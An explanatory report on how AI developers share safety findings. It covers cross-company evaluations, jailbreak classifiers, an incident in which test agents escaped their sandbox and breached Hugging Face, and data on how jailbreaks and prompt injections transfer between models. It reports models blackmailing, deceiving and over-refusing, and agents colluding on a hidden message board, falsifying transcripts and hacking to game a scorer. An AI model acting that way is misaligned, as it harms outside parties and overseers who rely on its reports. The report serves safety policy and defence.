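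In OpenAI's tests for hallucination, or made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, and o3 gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. None of the models could look anything up, which made these tests much harder than ordinary use. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each, that tempted a model to lie or cheat, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

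Anthropic tested models with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that plays the user in long simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, and a simple direct request was usually enough. But o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and in some extreme cases models encouraged what looked like delusions. o3 inappropriately refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In separate staged situations where blackmail was possible, o3 tried it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

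The companies already suspected most of what the scores showed. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to progress on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse in GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August. Anthropic reported that its newer model, Opus 4.1, was significantly better on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. Neither company credits the exercise with these improvements, so it is hard to say that the scores changed either company's models.

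The companies seem to have gained more from the test designs. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional subjects, such as whether a model will act as a whistleblower, because they went beyond what OpenAI normally tested. Bowman and colleagues suggest that other teams' tests are useful in general because designing a simulated situation involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

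Each company also found faults in its own tests by trying them on an unfamiliar model. OpenAI's automated grader tended to mark Claude down when it steered a harmful request towards a legitimate answer without bluntly refusing. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the apparent gap between the companies' reasoning models on one jailbreak test to such errors. Anthropic had built its testing software around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of transcripts. A company that tests only its own models might never notice problems like these. They are also a reason not to use the scores to rank the models.

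OpenAI noticed a difference between o3 and Opus 4 that bears on the reasoning experiment. When o3 planned to lie, its chain of thought was usually explicit about it. Opus 4 often deceived without any language of deception in its reasoning. Opus 4 is one of the models whose reasoning Anthropic had exposed during training. Nobody has shown that the exposure caused the difference, and the two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives both companies a reason to check. Anthropic couldn't make the same comparison because it had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

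Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of their work, because these exercises take a lot of organising and require each side to learn the other's systems. They think publishing test materials will reach more people. Anthropic has released several sets, including SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitor noticing the second. Other developers can run these tests without Anthropic's help. However, published tests may end up in the training data of later models, which could then do well on them without being any safer.

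### A published safeguard

Anthropic has also published a method for blocking jailbreaks and reported how much extra computing it needs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. For chemistry, it might allow explanations of school experiments and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden content, and software rephrases them, translates them and adds known jailbreak techniques. The team uses these examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's answer. The second checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

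To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

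That version refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical one. In automated tests with jailbreaks that were not in its training data, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and led it to refuse about four more requests in every thousand. Human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the early version, not on the later one with the low refusal rate.

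A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the original method. It checked the question and the answer separately, so it could miss a harmful exchange in which each looked innocent. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the question, then reduced the computation it needed in two stages. The table shows how the designs performed against human testers. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

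| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Running cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Cheap screen, then a full check if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Final version | Lowest rate of the four | More than 1,700 hours of testing | Lowest rate of the four | 0.025 |

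The final version saves money by reusing numbers that the protected model already produces. A simple formula called a linear probe uses those numbers to screen every exchange, and only suspicious ones get a fuller check. When Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000. If the cost figures in the two papers are comparable, this version adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

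The evidence for robustness is good but has limits. Each row includes so few serious jailbreaks that the difference between 9 and 19 per million could be partly due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The classifiers also cover only a few weapons-related subjects. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers named them among several constructive attempts at existential safety, but judged the attempts "entirely inadequate". That judgement seems fair if the worry is an AI system with dangerous aims of its own, which the classifiers were not designed to stop.

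Another developer could build much of this without access to Claude by writing its own constitution, generating its own examples and training probes on its own model. During the first contest, a software fault unrelated to the classifiers let users receive up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after an answer had been flagged. Any company that cuts off answers partway through could check for the same fault. A company that publishes its model's weights would gain less, since users can run the model without the classifiers.

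Anthropic itself is the best-documented adopter of the classifiers so far. The Future of Life Institute lists them as Anthropic's contribution and credits other companies with different measures. To keep the system secure, Sharma and colleagues left out some details of how they trained the classifiers. This is a sensible compromise, since other developers mainly need the general design, while attackers would benefit most from the details of one company's version.

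### Methods that also make models more capable

The main objection to sharing methods is that a technique meant for safety can also make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues raised this objection about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual form of this method, a separate model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers use its predictions as the reward during training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and as part of ChatGPT's training.

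Safety researchers still disagree about whether it was wise to publish "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper on training AI systems with human feedback. Some argue that the technique turned language models into products, which attracted money and sped up the race to build stronger ones. Others reply that companies wanted useful assistants and would have found another way to make them, and that developers have also used the technique to train models to refuse harmful requests. The answer depends largely on how soon others would have discovered the technique, which we may never know with confidence.

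The findings in this section carry the risk to different degrees. Telling a developer not to penalise its model's reasoning does almost nothing to help it make the model more capable. Tests show where a model is weak, which can help its owner improve it. Classifiers don't make a model more intelligent, but Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards to allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities. A rival with a cheap, reliable classifier might therefore release a stronger model sooner, so a company also has a commercial reason to keep such a method to itself.

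Capability evaluations raise the problem most directly, because their purpose is to find out how much a model can do. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argues for sharing the tasks, the results and accounts of what models do well and badly, even if these contain small improvements that others could copy. He expects developers to take better precautions if they know how capable their systems are, and governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

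Christiano argues in part that speeding up AI progress now slows it later, because researchers use up the easy improvements early. He estimates that if improving AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, speeds up progress by a day now, about half a day will be regained later. He also thinks a day later is worth at least twice as much as a day now, since people will be able to study more dangerous systems directly. At double value, the half day regained makes up for the day lost, so on these figures the acceleration causes no net loss. If only a fifth of a day were regained, most of the loss would remain. Christiano considers anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day plausible, so the overall effect could be a loss or a gain.

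He gives other reasons to expect that publishing evaluations would speed up AI companies only a little. Companies already working as fast as they can have little room to speed up, and people outside the field learn more from published evaluations than do the engineers who use the models every day. Useful ideas also tend to appear in several places at about the same time. For instance, chain-of-thought prompting was discovered independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020.

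His argument has weak points, some of which he acknowledges. He helped to start the evaluation project he was defending. He was concerned mostly with AI systems taking control from people, so his estimate largely leaves out criminals who read an evaluation to learn which model to use. The benefit of early progress should also shrink as companies invest more in agents, and they have invested heavily since 2023. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking grew serious, which fits poorly with what OpenAI reported less than two years later.

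Even so, evaluators can share only part of an evaluation. In 2023, Christiano's colleagues at ARC Evals, an independent testing group, described their work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents they had built. Christiano thought they should eventually publish considerably more.

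## Incidents and near misses: what others can learn from them

The near miss in the worked example was worth sharing despite the downsides of admitting to it. In a real incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Both companies published accounts of it, and OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records. These sources give unusually good evidence of what other developers can learn from an incident and of the downsides of reporting one.

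### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026, a few days after finding an intruder in its production systems. An autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. The company had closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open-weight model on their own servers instead, and Hugging Face recommended that other defenders have one ready before they need it.

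On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident that occurred while it was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Within three days, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more detail. On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts at other services, and a few more accounts during other tests.

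Much of OpenAI's full technical report, published on August 26, concerned events before the breach. During training runs in May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By May 26 some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using this message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

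In early July the agents overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on July 7. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on July 19, and on July 20 investigators matched credentials the agents had collected with ones Hugging Face had already replaced. In its July statement, OpenAI had said only that its security team discovered the activity internally.

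OpenAI also invited Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found a different motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

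Knowing the motive helps anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A developer that had read only the July statement might have concentrated on keeping test answers off the internet. The August findings suggest looking at the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198.

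The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, could remove non-public information, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. But they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

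### What the disclosure led others to find

On July 30, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said it had begun reviewing its past tests "in response to" the incident at OpenAI, and encouraged other AI companies to do the same. This is direct evidence that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents of its own.

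Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest was in April, three months before anyone looked for such cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, which left the test environment connected to the internet while the models did a routine hacking exercise.

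Anthropic had not found the incidents before OpenAI's disclosure, and it acted on that disclosure within days, so both *n* and *u* in the earlier calculation were high in its case. It also needed very little detail, since it announced its results almost four weeks before OpenAI's technical report came out.

It is unclear whether the disclosure had the same effect at Meta or Google. A report from either company soon afterwards would not prove that it did, because outsiders were already finding incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had recently documented dozens across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

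### General lessons and local details

The table separates what any developer could take from OpenAI's reports from details that matter mainly to one system.

| What went wrong at OpenAI | What another developer could do | Details specific to one system |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment had no direct internet access but could reach a server that did | Treat every service that a test can reach as a possible way out | The flaws in that server's software |
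| Separate runs shared a login and could leave messages on the server | Give each run its own credentials and storage | How the agents wrote their messages |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests | Monitor internal tests as well as released products | The settings of OpenAI's monitor |
| Early signs did not reach the leaders handling the outage | Decide in advance who must hear of such signs and who can stop a run | OpenAI's division of duties |
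| Many tasks had no known solution | Look for impossible tasks, and reward models for stopping safely | Which 198 tasks the models never solved |

The lesson about isolation also applied to Anthropic, although its tests failed for a different reason. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out, whereas Anthropic's models already had a connection they should not have had. Checking what a test environment could actually reach would have exposed the problem at either company, but knowing how to exploit OpenAI's server would not have helped Anthropic find its mistake.

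The details did help the companies that could fix the flaws. OpenAI reported the server flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and Willison notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Any business that uses the software can protect itself by installing the update, without learning how the attack worked. Hugging Face needed to know how the agents had got into its systems, but few others did.

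The evidence on monitoring is weaker than OpenAI makes it sound. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved the monitor with hindsight, specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so its success on the same incident is little evidence of how it would handle a new one. METR and Redwood didn't check the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit (Greenblatt, 2026). The monitor also depends on models continuing to write their plans down, as they did very openly in this incident, even when planning to deceive the scorer.

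OpenAI also reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with the standing instructions and software of the released version of ChatGPT. Another developer might find a similar drop, but would have to measure it. Developers could more easily copy OpenAI's new rule that staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

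The attack also held lessons for companies that weren't involved. For example, every developer whose model has cybersecurity safeguards could check whether those safeguards block people responding to a break-in. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models.

### Voluntary sharing and formal reports

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from formal incident reports. OpenAI's public statement in July and its private message to JFrog were both voluntary sharing. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement comes closer to a formal incident report, but it was a victim's complaint about an unknown attacker, not a developer's account of its own model.

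OpenAI may not have had to report anything. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define them the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

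Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of these conditions, especially the last. They were writing in July, when nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of those examined. That strengthens the case for deception. However, OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and saw little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. A court might not regard deceiving a scorer as deceiving the developer. The risk of catastrophe would still be hard to establish.

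Arnold and Llerena point out that such laws are circular. A company may need a full investigation to learn whether an incident counts as deception, but reports are meant to reveal that kind of information. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of many more events, including those involving unreleased models, and would let authorities demand more detail and investigate when a report leaves questions unanswered. To limit the burden, companies could in some cases send a simple notice first and the details later, or report anonymously or in aggregate. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, far less than OpenAI published voluntarily.

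The Forum favours a narrower definition of a reportable incident, warning that a broad one would give authorities too many reports and make serious cases harder to spot. It also thinks companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its own members' agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include model autonomy, so a test that got out of control could plausibly qualify. Both proposals give companies time to investigate before they have to provide a full account.

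Neither would have helped much with the warning signs in May and June. The leaders in charge of incident response at OpenAI didn't know about the message board, so they could not have told a regulator or a competitor about it. A company has to get such information to the right people on its own staff before it can share it with others.

### A proposed exchange for near misses

On August 4, members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence and notify any organisation affected by an incident. Reviewers would examine everything involved, from the model and its safeguards to the people and suppliers around it, and turn what they learned into guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for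 Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that SAFE might also publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks. Under the draft principles, no single vendor could control SAFE's findings.

The Linux Foundation, which announced the plan with NVIDIA, argued that organisations mostly investigate AI incidents internally, so others never learn from them. Commenting on the proposal, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that successful attacks make the news, but near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails, usually go unreported, even though another company running a similar system could learn from them. He added that there may be no patch for an agent's bad behaviour, so the usual system for reporting software flaws does not suit such cases.

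An event at OpenAI on May 8 fits his description. An agent had a spreadsheet task that required files it could not access. It tried to get around the restriction through the internal server and failed. Another developer could have learned from this that an impossible task may lead an agent to attack the systems around it, two months before agents did so at Hugging Face. At the time, though, it was one failed attempt among a huge number of training runs. SAFE would need a way to decide which near misses to review, or it would receive the flood of reports that the Forum fears.

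SAFE was a set of draft principles when its backers announced it and asked others to help write the guidelines. It is unclear how far it has progressed since.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies have had longer than AI companies to decide what to do with crash records. Barton-Cooper's *On closed-door AI safety research* describes an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which one participant called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution from it would be first to market. Another suspected that every company hoped to have "the only dataset that has all the secret information".

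AI companies have similar worries about raw records. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from its models' reasoning and removed some figures from the METR and Redwood report, much as car companies feared that their data would reveal how their systems worked. But a written lesson such as "Check what your test environment can reach" gives a competitor almost nothing to sell, and a company can share it without sharing any transcripts. The car study is therefore a better guide to whether developers will share transcripts than to whether they will share conclusions.

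The incentives also differ between self-driving car companies and language model developers. Barton-Cooper notes that car companies have to demonstrate safety before they can deploy their systems, while language model developers do not, and that car buyers already care a great deal about safety. A regulator that controls access to the road can demand crash data in exchange for that access. A crash on a public street is also hard to hide, while the only record of an AI agent's failed escape may be in its developer's logs.

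### The cost of reporting first

OpenAI's disclosure quickly raised the question of legal liability. In August, the security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

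Candour also gave critics more material. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with missed signs taken from OpenAI's own technical report. Arnold and Llerena expect this to happen whenever reporting is mostly voluntary, because companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about deterring companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

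Still, OpenAI had less choice about disclosing than a company with a true near miss. Hugging Face had announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might well have identified it anyway, and OpenAI would then have had to explain both the breach and the silence. Anthropic's decision is better evidence that a company will volunteer bad news, since Anthropic searched old records and published what it found. But it did so after OpenAI had taken the first criticism.

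A confidential exchange would reduce some of these drawbacks, but it could not promise much secrecy to a company whose model had harmed someone else. SAFE's draft principles require timely notice to affected organisations, which might then go to the police or the press. A near miss often has no victim to notify, so companies may be more willing to report one.

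## Specific exploits: how much another developer gains from them

In the worked example, an exploit that worked on one in ten of the other developers' models was not worth sending to them, but the numbers were guesses. For real exploits, researchers have measured how often an attack that works on one model also works on another, how easily a developer could find such attacks on its own, and whether one example is enough to build a defence.

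The argument that another developer gains little from an exploit runs as follows:

1. The exploit may not work on the other developer's model, which had different training and sits behind different safeguards.
2. The other developer may already know the technique, since many jailbreaks combine tricks that people have posted online.
3. Knowing that a prompt works may not show the developer how to block it.
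4. If the prompt leaks, attackers can use it the same day.

Sharing an exploit helps another developer less if it transfers poorly to their models, if they already know about it, or if it has no fix. These factors multiply, so any one of them can bring the benefit close to zero, and the benefit can still be small when one of them doesn't apply to a particular exploit.

### How often exploits transfer

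Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. In July of that year, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for strings of characters that made small open-weight models more likely to start agreeing to a harmful request. The search requires a model's weights, so the team could not run it on ChatGPT, but they could test the finished strings there. When they tried several strings per request, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and roughly half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the strings might have worked so well on OpenAI's models because one of the open-weight models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations.

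Those models are now obsolete, but transfer is still uneven. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a far larger test, a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people tried to get 22 models to break their rules while working as agents in 44 simulated jobs. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. In one job, the aim was to make a model acting as a medical clerk hand over another patient's records.

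The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company tended to fail in the same ways. A selection of 4,700 attacks also worked well on two models that had not been included, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One template, in which only the request had to be changed, succeeded in 45% to 58% of the tasks on three of Google's Gemini models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. But most attacks were specific to one model and one task.

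*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rates from a later Gray Swan competition. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for somebody else. The 464 participants had to make the agent do something harmful and usually keep the user from noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

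| Model that the attacks had originally beaten | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, more than 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

In the worked example, sharing the exploit broke even at a transfer rate of about 23%. By that standard, an attack that beats Opus 4.5 is worth sending to every other developer in the competition, while Anthropic would gain almost nothing from one that beats Qwen. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to beat a well-defended model, an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weak one.

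The comparison used only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5. Participants could also see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for others, which may make transfer look more common than it is. But many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, so a 50% success rate on another developer's model indicates more transfer than it first appears to.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same one-way pattern in agents that browse the web. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 on a task also hijacked other models on the same task 82.5% of the time on average. Many injections that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest model.

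*APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that can make payments, by contrast found little transfer between models. It ran every attack on all 14 models. Excluding the level where the agent's own prompt told it to comply, 83 of 2,809 attacks got at least one model to make a payment it was not allowed to make. Of those 83, 43 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five. On average, an attack that worked on one model also worked on 0.7 of the other 13, a transfer rate of about 5%.

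The two results may differ less than they seem to. The highest rates in the Gray Swan data come from attacks on the most robust model, while the 5% is an average over attacks of every strength. *APort Vault* also counts only completed payments, and notes that the requests models made carried over far more readily.

Attack techniques transfer between models better than individual prompts do. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models, and the strongest succeeded more than 90% of the time on as many as eight. These attacks are procedures that may search for a new prompt each time, so a developer can use them even if someone else's finished prompt doesn't work on its model.

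Whether a jailbreak transfers also depends partly on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The more similarly two models represented text internally, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks, but no very similar pair had low transfer.

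A tester can therefore roughly estimate *a*, the chance that a finding applies to the recipient's system, before telling anyone. The estimate should be high if the exploit beat a well-defended model or if the recipient's model is closely related to the one tested, and low if the exploit beat a weak model and the recipient's is strong. But much of the recent evidence comes from hijacked agents rather than from jailbreaks that get a model to help with a weapon. Those jailbreaks may transfer less, because some companies guard such subjects with their own extra classifiers.

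### What other developers already know

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the best available test of how far an attacker can get with techniques that anybody can look up. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of its own. Some carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, put pressure on the model or follow up on its answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

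The team tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any domain.

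| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The team also tested earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either.

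The table's costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent by the number of jailbreaks found. This can't be done for a model in which none were found, so the $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak exists for that model, FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker using its method would have to spend at least that much to find it.

Timm and colleagues also work out the cost for all four models in the same way:

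cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about a hundred. It also discounts near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are only a little easier to find than one. By this estimate, finding a universal jailbreak in one domain costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where random search found none for either model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least 24 to 139 times as much to break, depending on the comparison.

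These results support the claim that other developers could already know most techniques. Google and SpaceXAI, which make the two weaker models, could have collected the same list and run the same search without the expert. Across models and domains, the expert's combinations succeeded most where the random ones did (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert was mostly getting more out of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

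The team rarely used published prompts word for word, because it expected companies to have blocked any that had circulated widely. Instead, it wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms. If the team was right, an exact prompt loses much of its value to other developers once it becomes well known, but its mechanism remains useful.

### The minimal standard and the limits of the test

FAR.AI also turned its list of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help from it with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting the standard with layers of protection, including independent filters on the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring of its reasoning or internal signals. They also recommend that developers test jailbreak techniques in combination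 and train models to prioritize their developers' instructions over users'.

Failing the standard is informative because a developer can fail on attacks that others already block, but passing proves much less. The test used only static attacks and left out methods that query a model repeatedly and refine the attack after each response, although Timm and colleagues say these can work especially well on the most robust models. Five days after FAR.AI published the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a perfect score, to help with cyberattacks.

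Even among static attacks, if none of 1,000 random tries succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that means some 300,000 could work.

The test has other limits. It covered chat but not agents, and FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help a real attacker. Its automated judge missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled, so the totals for Grok and Gemini may be too low. The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

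The test also cannot show what the companies knew. The right people at a company may not have read about a public technique, let alone tried it together with 66 others.

### Missing effort or missing information

If weak safeguards come mainly from a lack of effort, sending a developer another exploit will do little to improve them. FAR.AI leans towards this explanation. Its summary of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

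Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar view from his own team's testing. His conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew. The later one took more than seven hours. Davies credited the companies' investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training, and saw little sign that greater intelligence alone makes models resist jailbreaks. His team had still broken every model it had tested.

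Differences between subjects within a single model support the same conclusion. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains and did worse in some. SpaceXAI was apparently able to block known techniques in the subject it worked on, and it probably would not have needed a competitor's secret to do the same for explosives.

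But information can also affect effort, because a developer with limited staff can use evidence that a particular attack works on its model to decide what they do next. Davies's team has found attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, reported them and helped to fix them, so the companies with the strongest safeguards have also had good information about their own weaknesses. This supports reporting exploits to the affected developer, but it doesn't show that the companies needed to hear about attacks on one another's models.

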